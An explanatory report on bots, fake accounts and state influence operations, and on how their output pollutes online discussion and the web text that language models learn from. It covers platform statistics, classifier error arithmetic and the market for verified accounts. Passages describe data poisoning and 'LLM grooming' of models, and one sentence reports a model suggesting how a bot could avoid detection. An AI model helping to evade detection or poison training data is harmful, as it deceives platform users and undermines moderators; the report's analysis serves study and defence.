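# Bots, Fake Accounts and State Influence Operations as Pollution of Online Information and AI Training Data

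## What counts as a bot, a fake account and a state influence operation

Social media platforms, forums and news sites carry a lot of material from automated accounts, people posing as someone else, and governments that hide their role in what they publish. Researchers first studied how this material affects human readers, especially around elections. Developers now train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT on text from the web, so a post written to sway a voter or sell a product can also end up in the data that shapes what a chatbot writes.

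People use the word "bot" for a moderation script, a Russian office worker with several invented names, and the Google program that indexes web pages. Much of the alarm about a fake internet, and some of the reassurance, comes from applying a number that describes one of these to another.

### Accounts that software runs

A bot is an account or program that acts online wholly or partly by automation, whether it is harmful, useful or neither, though some people use the word more narrowly. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, finds no clear definition. Some of the definitions it quotes cover any automated account on a social network, and others include hijacked accounts. The bots that matter most for public discussion are social bots, which *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) describes as algorithms that automatically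 produce content and interact with humans on social media.

Many bots are useful and openly automated. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, enforces rules that each community's moderators set, and it has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) grouped 3,389 Reddit bots into 18 types by their timing, wording, topics and choice of communities. They found the bots through Reddit users, who vote by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to accounts they think are automated, and kept only accounts with at least ten votes. Covert bots may well delete themselves before they collect ten, so the study mainly describes bots that other users tolerate.

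Even in that friendly sample, one of the 18 types advertises adult content. It was busy at the end of 2023, when automated promotion was widespread in Reddit's communities for adult-content creators. An account of this kind is a commercial spam bot, run to attract customers rather than to influence politics. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) mentions another spam operation, which OpenAI attributed to a marketing company in the Philippines.

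Helpful and harmful bots can run on much the same software. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) gives RemindMeTweets as an example of a helpful bot. This Twitter account, now defunct, reminded users of a post after a time they chose. Someone who can automate one account can automate thousands and use them for spam or for astroturfing, which means staging what looks like spontaneous public support.

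Researchers call an account a cyborg when a person and a program share it, but they haven't agreed on how much automation it takes. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) raises the question of whether someone who schedules tweets with Tweetdeck, a widely used tool, already qualifies. The question mattered in practice because a little human activity was enough to make the best academic detectors of the time fail. *Social Bots* (2017) counts partly human-steered accounts as bots, as does the broad definition above. Generative AI has since made bots harder to distinguish from people, because bots can now post text that reads like a person's. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* reports that older detectors that judge an account by its content are ineffective against such text.

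### People behind false names

A fake account misrepresents who runs it, and either software or a person may run it. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) distinguishes social bots, which an algorithm controls, from trolls, who are real people trying to disrupt a community and provoke its members. Many trolls are unpaid. The best-known paid trolls worked for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram before the 2016 US presidential election. A detector that looks for machine-like behaviour finds little in such accounts because people typed the posts. Clickworkers, whom customers pay to do by hand what a bot would do automatically, get past spam filters for the same reason.

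Fake accounts are not always harmful. Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, explained that the company's estimate included personal profiles people had set up for their pets when they should have made a page. Schultz, then Facebook's vice-president of analytics, counted these as misclassified accounts and reserved enforcement for abusive ones.

An account can therefore be a bot, a fake account, or both. AutoModerator is a bot but isn't fake. The St Petersburg personas were fake, though most of them were not bots. An automated follower with a stolen photograph is both a bot and a fake account.

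### Networks, and the states behind some of them

A single fake persona persuades few people, so operators run accounts in groups, which can make one opinion look like many. Platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, reserves the term for sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection. The European Union's diplomatic service uses the term similarly, for organised, deliberate efforts to mislead audiences through multiple fake accounts (EEAS, 2026).

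Such a network is objectionable because it deceives people about who is speaking. Meta applies its rule regardless of content or ideology, so a network that posts only true statements can still break it. The network doesn't have to use automation, and automated accounts that act together can belong to real people. During the 2017 British general election, for example, volunteers gave political campaigners their real profiles to automate.

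An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a public reads, discusses or believes. It is a state operation when a government runs it or pays for it. The operations most relevant to this report hide their sponsor. In 2020 and 2021, for example, the US military ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Filipinos and disparaged China's Covid-19 vaccine. US defence officials acknowledged the campaign in 2024, after Reuters had exposed it.

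Sponsors of influence operations seldom admit their role, and outsiders can often identify the country an operation came from but not who paid for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Telegram channel called American Observer, which posed as an American outlet. One of the ChatGPT users whom OpenAI traced to Russia had made the channel's profile picture and repeatedly asked for summaries of its activity in Russian. OpenAI judged the accounts very likely Russian in origin but did not attribute them to the Russian government. Meta's policy also separates location from sponsorship. It defines foreign interference as activity by operators in a different country from their audience, which would include a private firm abroad and exclude a government deceiving its own citizens. An earlier version of the policy had a separate entry for operations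 attributable to a government. EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China, though its sample reflects the regions and languages it monitors.

Governments also shape what people read without using fake accounts. State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet publishes it. It can run in a real newspaper under a real journalist's name. This distinction matters a lot for AI because there is strong evidence that such text has entered training data, but little evidence about bot posts.

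### From St Petersburg to ChatGPT

Bots and fake accounts were an academic subject until the Internet Research Agency's work in 2016 made them a political one. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, financed the company, and in February 2018 US prosecutors indicted him and twelve other Russians over its activities. Facebook had already conceded in 2017 that its platform suffered from "false amplifications", though *Social Bots* notes that Facebook did not use the term "social bot". Meta, Facebook's parent company, has reported more than 200 takedowns since 2017, covering espionage and harassment networks as well as influence operations. In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had closed accounts linked to such operations, and that its services had not significantly increased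 their audiences. By 2025 one in four of the incidents that EEAS detected involved AI tools. AI had also become a topic of these operations by 2026, when OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts, probably run from China, that had covertly joined American arguments about technology policy. One blamed AI data centres for families' rising electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs.

### Why "half of internet traffic is bots" is not about users

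In June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose internet infrastructure millions of websites use, announced that automated systems were making 57.5% of requests for web pages. Osmonbekov (2026) argues in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that this turned an old forum theory, that non-human activity dominates the internet, into a measurable fact.

A request is the message that a browser or program sends to a server to fetch something. A count of requests is not a count of people, accounts or posts. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) contrasts a shopper who opens five tabs to compare cameras with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, which can open thousands of pages for the same job. If 1,000 people open five pages each and one agent opens 5,000, the agent accounts for half of the traffic but is only one of 1,001 visitors.

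Most of these programs never post anything. According to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot*, the harmless ones include crawlers that index pages for search engines and scripts that check whether a site is working, while the malicious ones try out stolen passwords, send spam or copy content without permission. People spend much of their time online in apps, video streams and endless feeds, which generate far fewer rapid page requests than agents do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, Cloudflare boss laments*. A social network could therefore be full of bots even if most web traffic came from people, or have few bots even if most web traffic was automated.

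The share of requests that are automated does not show what share of users are bots. More than 90% of requests from Gibraltar are automated, but TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* attributes this to factors such as hosting, routing and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from).

The percentage also depends on which requests one counts. A browser that opens a page usually fetches images, scripts and other parts too, and bots made only 35.5% of all the requests that Cloudflare handled in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at 53% for 2025, but its series and Cloudflare's measure different populations, as TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) warned about the previous edition. It is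 also unclear when bots overtook people, because Cloudflare's review of 2025, summarised in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, already had people making only 43.5% of page requests. Prince called the classification "a bit messy". It can also undercount bots, since AI agents that browse like people often slip past the filters.

Estimating how many social media users are real requires a count of accounts, which none of this provides. Meta, for example, claims that fakes make up around 4% of its monthly active users, according to Social Media Today.

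### How a chatbot comes to repeat what is on the web

Some crawlers gather the text that AI models learn from. In July 2026, about half of the requests from AI crawlers were for training, according to Cloudflare data that TechnologyChecker compiled. Another 40% came from crawlers with mixed purposes. Google's crawler, for example, collects pages for both its search engine and its models. Users triggered fewer than 3% of the requests.

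A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. During training it receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word. A procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more probable. This is repeated over trillions of words. Given "The capital of France is", the model comes to favour "Paris" because many pages in its training text continue that way. Nobody enters the fact directly, and the model keeps no record of which pages it came from.

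A claim that appears on thousands of pages generally influences a model more than one that appears once, and training a model to predict text does not distinguish between a thousand similar posts from a thousand people and a thousand from one office. Any check on where the posts came from has to happen earlier, when developers assemble and filter the training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns. Much of that text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After this stage, developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which can soften or override what it learned before.

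Many chatbots can also search the live web while they answer, which is called retrieval. Software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from some of the results along with the user's question. The model uses that text to write its answer, but the numbers it learned in training do not change. A false page can therefore affect answers the day it is published and stop affecting them once the search engine no longer returns it. A falsehood learned in training takes longer to appear and is harder to remove, because developers have to retrain or correct the model. A chatbot that repeats propaganda may have got it either way, and readers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

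### Pollution and poisoning

Pollution is material that misstates who is speaking or how many people agree, or that crowds out better material, whether or not anyone meant to harm a dataset. Data poisoning is deliberately placing material in a dataset to change how a model trained on it behaves. The difference is intent. The staff in St Petersburg wrote for American voters, so if a crawler later copied their posts into a corpus, the posts polluted it. If they had written the same posts for a model to learn from, that would have been poisoning, though the effect on the model may well have been identical.

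Bots can pollute training data without deceiving anyone. AutoModerator's 600 million comments are useful on Reddit, but many of them are template notices, and a developer who added them all to a corpus without filtering would dilute the conversation in it with boilerplate.

Intent is also the hardest part to establish from outside. In her foreword to the EEAS report, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that operators are "grooming" language models by flooding the internet with false information. This practice, known as LLM grooming, means publishing in bulk so that models will learn the material or cite it. Trying to make models learn it is a form of data poisoning, while citation works through retrieval and doesn't require the material to be in a training dataset. A site that publishes thousands of articles a week may equally be after search rankings or human readers, so its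 output doesn't prove that its owners were targeting models or that any model changed.

The larger question is how much damage all this is doing now to human discussion and to the models that learn from it, and how that compares with the harms researchers have predicted from AI. Those include swarms of AI personas, large-scale deliberate poisoning, and model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose variety and accuracy. The Russian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in August 2026 shows why the comparison is difficult. It centred on a supposed expert institute with an address in Israel and an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's site, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The campaign used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, and hardly anyone saw them,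 though the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Judged by its readership, the operation was small, but it also put credible-looking pages on the open web, where crawlers could collect them, and view counts don't measure how those pages might affect a model.

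## How many accounts are fake or automated, and why estimates disagree

Platforms publish many figures on fake accounts, but most count removals. Few companies publish prevalence, the share of active accounts, posts or views that is fake or automated at a given time. Academics have tried to estimate prevalence from outside, using software that scores how bot-like an account looks. Most of this work was on Twitter, where the best-known academic estimate was two to three times the company's own figure. Some critics think most of the accounts this method labelled as bots belonged to people.

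### Facebook's billion removals and its 5%

Meta said in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 that it had acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people (those who use it on a given day) in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth.

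These figures can both be true because removals accumulate over a quarter, while the percentage describes a single day. The number of fake accounts that exist at any moment is roughly the number created each day multiplied by how many days they last. Removing 1.1 billion accounts in a quarter means removing about 12 million a day. If each lasted an hour, only half a million would exist at any moment. If they lasted nine days on average, there would be about 108 million, which is close to 5% of the 2.1 billion daily users that Facebook last reported, for the end of 2023. That average could also combine two groups with very different lifespans. If nine in ten fakes disappeared within minutes, the others would have to last about three months each to produce the same total.

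A split like that is plausible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company catches many fake accounts within minutes of their creation, and that its removal figures exclude the millions of sign-ups it blocks every day. Schultz's 2019 explanation of Facebook's method gives the example of a clumsy attacker who creates a hundred million accounts that Facebook deletes immediately. The removal count rises by a hundred million, although no user saw any of the accounts. If Facebook had blocked the same attacker at the sign-up page, the count would not have changed.

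This is why the number of fake accounts removed swings so widely. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that removals had fallen from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. PPC Land reports yearly totals of 6.5 billion in 2019, 2.62 billion in 2023 and 3.5 billion in 2025. The 2019 total was 2.7 times Facebook's monthly active users. VAB, a trade body for video companies that compete with Meta for advertising, compiled these totals from Meta's data and presents them as a warning to advertisers, but they could equally reflect aggressive enforcement.

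Meta also told the committee that, of the fake accounts it removed, its systems had found 99.9% before any user reported them. The figure covers only accounts that Meta removed, so it can't show how many fakes Meta missed.

The 5% is more useful, though it is imprecise. In past financial filings, Meta said it based the estimate on an internal review of a limited sample of accounts and on considerable judgement. The estimate also includes some harmless accounts, such as personal profiles for businesses and pets. The 5% is a share of daily active users, but for the first half of 2025 Meta reported fakes as 3% and then 4% of *monthly* active users. A hundred million fakes that log in every day would be 3.3% of three billion monthly users but 5% of two billion daily ones, so much of the apparent rise from 3% to 5% during 2025 may come from the change in denominator.

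Very few of these accounts belong to the influence operations that get most of the attention. The six networks that Meta described to the committee, from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan, together had about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts. Many of the rest are spam accounts run for money. State activity could therefore rise while the quarterly total fell, and the total would not show the rise.

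### TikTok, LinkedIn and X

TikTok's fake-account removals vary about as much as Facebook's. TikTok removed 76.9 million fake accounts worldwide between April and June 2025, according to The Himalayan Times. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) reports 147.7 million for the last quarter of 2025, and Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* reports 86.3 million for the first quarter of 2026. A joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 and now reports separately, so the worldwide figures before and after that date may not cover the same accounts.

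The American report shows how much the total depends on what a company chooses to count. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June 2026 and blocked 64.8 million spam accounts at sign-up. Under Facebook's rules, only the 14.6 million would be counted, but a company that wanted a higher figure could report the combined 79.4 million. TikTok also removed 781.4 million fake followers, but this figure counts links between accounts, so one fake account that follows fifty people is counted fifty times. Removals and blocked sign-ups were both well above the levels in earlier reports, which Hutchinson notes could mean more spam or better detection.

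Social Media Today reports, citing LinkedIn's filing under EU law, that the company detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. LinkedIn gives no total. According to the same article, the site has 1.3 billion members, but only about 30% of its EU members are active. Abandoned fake profiles still count as members, so the fake share of membership would mean little.

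Two official counts of the accounts that X, formerly Twitter, suspended in 2024 differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An X executive told British MPs that the company had suspended 800 million accounts that year for manipulation and spam, according to Cluley's *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (2026). That is more than twice the 300 million monthly users cited in Lisboeta News' *Social network X suspends 800 million accounts in 2024 related to manipulation* (2026), and X removed several hundred million more accounts late in 2025. ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover* gives only 5.3 million suspensions for the first half of 2024. A heading in X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* describes the enforcement totals as "excluding spam and platform manipulation", so the smaller figure probably covers offences such as abuse and leaves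 out nearly all the bots.

None of these three companies' figures gives the share of remaining accounts that is fake, and some measures that once helped are no longer published. Meta has not published its estimates of false and duplicate accounts in its filings to the US financial regulator since 2023, PPC Land reports, and it stopped giving Facebook's monthly users in 2024. Meta (2026), its second-quarter results, gives 3.60 billion daily people across all its apps, so outsiders can't turn 5% of Facebook's daily users into a current number of accounts. Twitter's estimate appeared in the same kind of filing, which the company stopped making after Elon Musk took it private in October 2022.

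### How a bot classifier works

Without those figures, outsiders have to judge accounts one by one from public information. Platform staff have a large advantage because they can also see phone numbers, IP addresses and the devices used to log in.

Researchers train a bot classifier on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". Software turns each account into a list of features, such as its age, how often and at what hours it posts, how many followers it has and the wording of its posts. Training then finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. The classifier gives each new account a score, often between 0 and 1, and the researcher picks a threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Lowering the threshold catches more bots but also mislabels more humans as bots.

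Bot detectors depend on accounts already labelled as bot or human, and good labels are scarce. TwiBot-22, a widely used dataset of a million Twitter users, was labelled by combining eight hand-written rules with the outputs of seven existing classifiers. A new detector's high score on it therefore partly reflects agreement with older detectors.

The results can be modest even by that standard. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* trained three encoders, language models better suited to sorting text than writing it, on samples from TwiBot-22. The models classified 76% to 77% of accounts correctly using only account details such as the profile and its statistics.

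### Why a good detector can still flag mostly people

Suppose 5% of a platform's accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the human accounts. Out of 10,000 accounts, 500 are bots, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 human accounts. In total it flags 925 accounts, or 9.25% of the platform, and only about 49% of the flagged accounts are bots.

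A researcher who reported the flagged share as the share of bots would announce almost twice the true figure. The error comes from the sheer number of humans, since a small slice of a very large group can outnumber most of a small one. If *p* is the true share of bots, *c* the share of bots caught and *w* the share of humans wrongly flagged, then:

flagged share = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Rearranging gives the correction:

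*p* = (flagged share − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

In the example, this gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5%, the original figure. The correction is easy if one knows *c* and *w* for the accounts being studied, but researchers usually know them only for their labelled collection, which may be very different from the accounts on the platform.

By the same arithmetic, real detectors would perform poorly on a platform with few bots. The best of the three encoders above caught about 80% of the bots, and about 76% of the accounts it flagged were bots by the dataset's labels. Those results imply that half the accounts in the test set were bots and that the encoder wrongly flagged a quarter of the humans. If 5% of a platform's accounts were bots, the same error rates would lead it to flag 28% of all accounts, and about 14% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

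Companies can wrongly flag fewer real accounts by setting a high threshold, but they will miss more fake ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake, even though it removed less than 1% of everything people posted. That error rate covers posts and other content, so it doesn't show how often Meta deletes a real person's account as fake.

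### Twitter's "below 5%" and the academics' 9 to 15%

The best-known outside estimate comes from Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), who estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* still cited that range in 2025. Varol and colleagues applied a classifier with more than a thousand features to millions of English-speaking accounts. They got a range because they trained several versions of the classifier on different mixtures of simple and sophisticated bots, then calculated the share of accounts that scored above each version's threshold.

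That range is the share of accounts flagged as bots, so the correction above applies. With the error rates of the worked example, 9% flagged would mean 4.7% true bots, and 15% would mean 11.8%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of humans, a flagged share of 9% would be compatible with no bots. These error rates are invented, and the real ones may have been better. But without knowing the real rates precisely, we can't distinguish the lower end of the range from Twitter's own figure.

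Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable" daily active users, roughly those who logged in through a website or app that could show them advertisements. Its staff reviewed random samples of accounts by hand and could use private data. Twitter was also looking for spam, which is different from what Varol and colleagues measured, so a bot that posted earthquake warnings would not count. Many automated accounts post through a programming interface and never open a page with advertisements, so they would not be included in the total number of users either. Twitter also excluded spam accounts it had already identified. Both estimates could have been accurate, but Twitter never released the data needed to check its figure.

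The gap between estimates became part of a legal dispute in 2022, when Musk tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter. His lawyers used Botometer, a public tool descended from the classifier that Varol and colleagues described, and alleged that a third of visible accounts were false or spam. Twitter replied that Botometer had rated Musk's own account as very likely a bot earlier that year.

### The dispute over Botometer

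By then social scientists had been arguing about Botometer for some time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, ran it for three months on 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be bots or humans. It often mistook humans for bots and bots for humans, and it did worse in German than in English. Scores for the same account also changed over time, so even with a cautious threshold, an account could be classified as a bot one week and a human the next.

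In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed papers had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. Most of the accounts plainly belonged to ordinary people. They concluded that researchers in this whole line of work had been studying false positives.

In *Botometer 101* (2022), Botometer's developers Yang, Ferrara and Menczer advised against using an arbitrary threshold to split accounts into bots and humans. They recommended comparing the distribution of scores between groups and checking a sample by hand. For languages other than English, they offered a score that ignores the wording of posts. They noted that scores change because accounts change their behaviour and the developers update the model. To address the base-rate problem, Botometer also provides a second score that accounts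 for how rare bots are. In *Should We Agree to Disagree about Twitter's Bot Problem?*, Varol (2022) argued that any estimate depends on the definition of bot-like behaviour, the detection method and the accounts examined.

The point about definitions weakens Gallwitz and Kreil's most striking result, because they were looking for malicious accounts that pass as people and converse on their own, while Botometer is meant to detect automation of any kind. But it doesn't explain why so many of the flagged accounts showed no trace of automation. The advice on thresholds is sound, but many published studies had used a simple cut-off anyway, and their bot percentages deserve little trust. Comparisons between groups are more reliable if the tool makes the same mistakes in each group, though the German results suggest it may not.

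In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) tested very short decision trees, each a handful of yes-or-no questions about an account. The trees did nearly as well as the best tools on most of the standard datasets, but detectors trained on some datasets did poorly on others. If a team collects its bots from a spam network and its humans from a list of volunteers, a classifier can succeed by learning to tell those two sources apart, rather than bots from humans in general. Botometer's developers had already tried to handle the variety among bots by combining classifiers trained on different kinds, which helps with kinds that someone has already labelled.

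### Detection since language models and the loss of data

Language models have removed some of the clues that detectors relied on, such as repeated or clumsy text. In *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post with ChatGPT's help. They found the accounts because some had published the chatbot's stock refusals by mistake, so their search would have missed an operator who filtered out the refusals. Existing detectors could not reliably distinguish the accounts from human ones.

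Language models have had mixed results at spotting bots. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* tested three small open models by giving them account details. They classified 30% to 57% of accounts correctly, where random guessing would score about 50%. The worst model gave no usable answer for 45% of the accounts. Adding each user's three latest tweets lowered accuracy, by almost 16 percentage points for the best model. These models had seven or eight billion parameters and are far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a good detector could do today. The paper also cites earlier work in which models tuned on 1,000 labelled examples beat existing detectors by 9.1%. In that work, a model could also suggest which accounts a bot should follow or unfollow to avoid detection.

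Platforms may be gaining more from language models than outsiders are. Meta reported in December 2025 that, in one test, the newest models were better at recognising accounts that impersonate celebrities than both its automated systems and its human reviewers.

Outside researchers have lost access to much of their data. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, and the new prices were beyond most university budgets. Botometer can no longer score live accounts and offers only scores based on data it gathered before mid-2023. Nobody can now repeat the 2017 estimate on X using its original method. Some researchers study fakes whose origin they know because they bought them, as in NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). This tests a platform's defences but does not estimate how common fakes are.

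### What 3,389 known bots on Reddit can show

Another way around the classifier problem is to study accounts that everyone agrees are bots. Sun and colleagues did this with 3,389 Reddit accounts that users had voted on as bots. They measured 33 features of each account's activity, kept the 23 most informative, and grouped accounts that behaved alike. The features included how evenly a bot posts around the clock, how many communities it visits, how varied its vocabulary is, and whether users summon it by name.

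Some of the resulting 18 types focus on a subject, such as gaming, programming or politics. Others perform a task, including four that deal with moderation and governance. One conversational type includes bots from 2020 and 2021 that ran on GPT-2, an early language model, and mostly talked to one another in communities set up for the purpose. The types overlap considerably, with the grouping scoring 0.245 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones. Even so, a second clustering method produced a similar number of groups with much the same make-up.

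The number of active bots in the sample peaked during the Covid-19 pandemic and was already falling in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit began charging for access to its data. The mix of bot types hardly changed. Sun and colleagues see the decline as evidence against the popular idea that bot numbers only grow, but they warn that automation on Reddit may not have declined.

The study's sample includes only accounts that have received at least ten "good bot" or "bad bot" votes from users. Covert bots, which are built to pass as people, seldom collect that many, and users vote "good bot" more often than "bad bot". As language models make bots harder to recognise, fewer will collect votes, and the recorded population would shrink even if the real one were growing. Bots that only copy pages or send private messages never enter the sample. The study therefore can't measure what share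 of Reddit's accounts is automated.

### Shares of accounts, posts and views

Bots can make up a small share of accounts but a large share of posts. Reddit's AutoModerator is a single account, but Sun and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis because it is now about ten times as active as all their other bots combined. It would be a negligible share of the bot accounts in their sample but would produce around nine-tenths of the bot activity.

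Bots' share of views can be smaller than their share of accounts, even when their share of posts is much larger. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000 accounts, 50 are bots that post 40 times a day and 950 are people who post twice a day. Bots are 5% of the accounts but write 2,000 of the 3,900 daily posts, or 51%. If each bot post gets two views and each human post gets 100, bots receive about 2% of the views. A journalist could truthfully report any of these three percentages as the scale of the bot problem.

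Companies also switch between these measures. Meta measures fake accounts as a share of users, but nudity and violence as a share of views. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 0.4% of the videos published worldwide between April and June 2026. That figure isn't comparable to Facebook's 5% because it is a share of posts and covers every kind of rule-breaking.

For anyone who uses social media text as data, bots' share of posts matters more than their share of accounts. Akimitsu and Hounyo (2026), in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, study investors who buy summaries of what Twitter users think of a company's stock. Their model assumes that automated accounts post repeatedly and know nothing about the company, so a few of them can dilute a feed even when most contributors are informed people. The seller's data include the number of distinct accounts per tweet, which shows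 when a few accounts are writing a lot. It doesn't show which of them are bots, because human specialists also post about the same stock several times a day.

A crawler that gathers text for a language model copies posts and pages regardless of how many accounts wrote them or how many people saw them. For a training corpus, the relevant figure would be the bots' share of the text that remains after filtering, which neither Facebook's 5% nor Twitter's old estimate measures.

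## How fake accounts are made, sold and removed

Most large platforms text a one-time code to a phone number before they open an account, assuming that a working number belongs to a real person. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to those codes, often for a few cents. Other businesses use the codes to create accounts, then sell likes, comments and followers from them until the platform removes them. A team at Cambridge tracks the price of the codes, while NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, buys fake engagement and measures how much of it stays online.

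### What a phone verification costs

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a daily record of verification prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. They identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and now automatically collect prices and stock levels from a few of the larger ones. According to the index's *Methodology*, the average price is weighted by stock, so a low price has little effect on the average when few verifications are available at that price.

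The researchers' analysis in *Science* covers the year to 27 July 2025. Verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The team attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Worldwide, the average was about $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may cost more because they vet users more strictly. Strong demand would also raise prices, so the index doesn't rank platforms by the quality of their defences.

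The list price also understates the cost of a working account, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the gap comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they are often identifiable from their data as business lines, and many platforms now refuse them. A number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. If buyers had to pay for failures, a ten-cent number that worked 21% of the time would cost 48 cents per working account, while a forty-cent number that worked 90% of the time would cost 44 cents.

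Vendors can charge so little because they use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. They recover the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and whatever they earn from the rest is profit. In October 2025, investigators from Austria, Estonia and Latvia shut down a service that had supplied phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and seized 40,000 SIM cards. Its customers had set up close to 50 million fake accounts, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). The service covered more than 160 sites and apps, the State Police of Latvia reported in *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel”* (2025). That works out to about 1,250 accounts for every card seized, or about eight per card on each site or app, so the operators had probably used many more cards than the police found.

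### Why only some prices rise before elections

The Cambridge team also looked for signs of political demand. They tracked verification prices on eight platforms over the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Prices for the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The team found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

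Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, which show the country they come from. Someone who wants to pass as a local voter on these apps needs a local number, so demand concentrates on numbers from the country about to vote. On Facebook, an account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election without readers noticing the number's origin. Buyers can therefore use the cheapest numbers from any country, and the price for any one country need not change.

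That fits the data, but the team inferred the demand from prices without observing the buyers. Legitimate parties and marketers also send more messages before a vote, and some of them may buy numbers in bulk. The index probably misses some state activity. Anton Dek, the study's co-lead author, says state operators often rely on their own closed infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource part of the work to small vendors.

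### From a new account to a product

In its 2025 experiment, NATO StratCom COE tested how well platforms resist automated sign-ups. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software, which slowed sign-ups but did not prevent them. TikTok and YouTube did not require one. The researchers could not automate registration on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, because it accepts new users only through its mobile app.

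New accounts attract suspicion, so many operators let them mature first. The account likes posts, adds friends and joins groups until it has the history of an ordinary user. NATO StratCom COE described this stage, known in the trade as farming, in its 2024 edition. Some dealers farm accounts by hand, and others resell existing ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) lists 58 websites in this resale market, some public and others underground.

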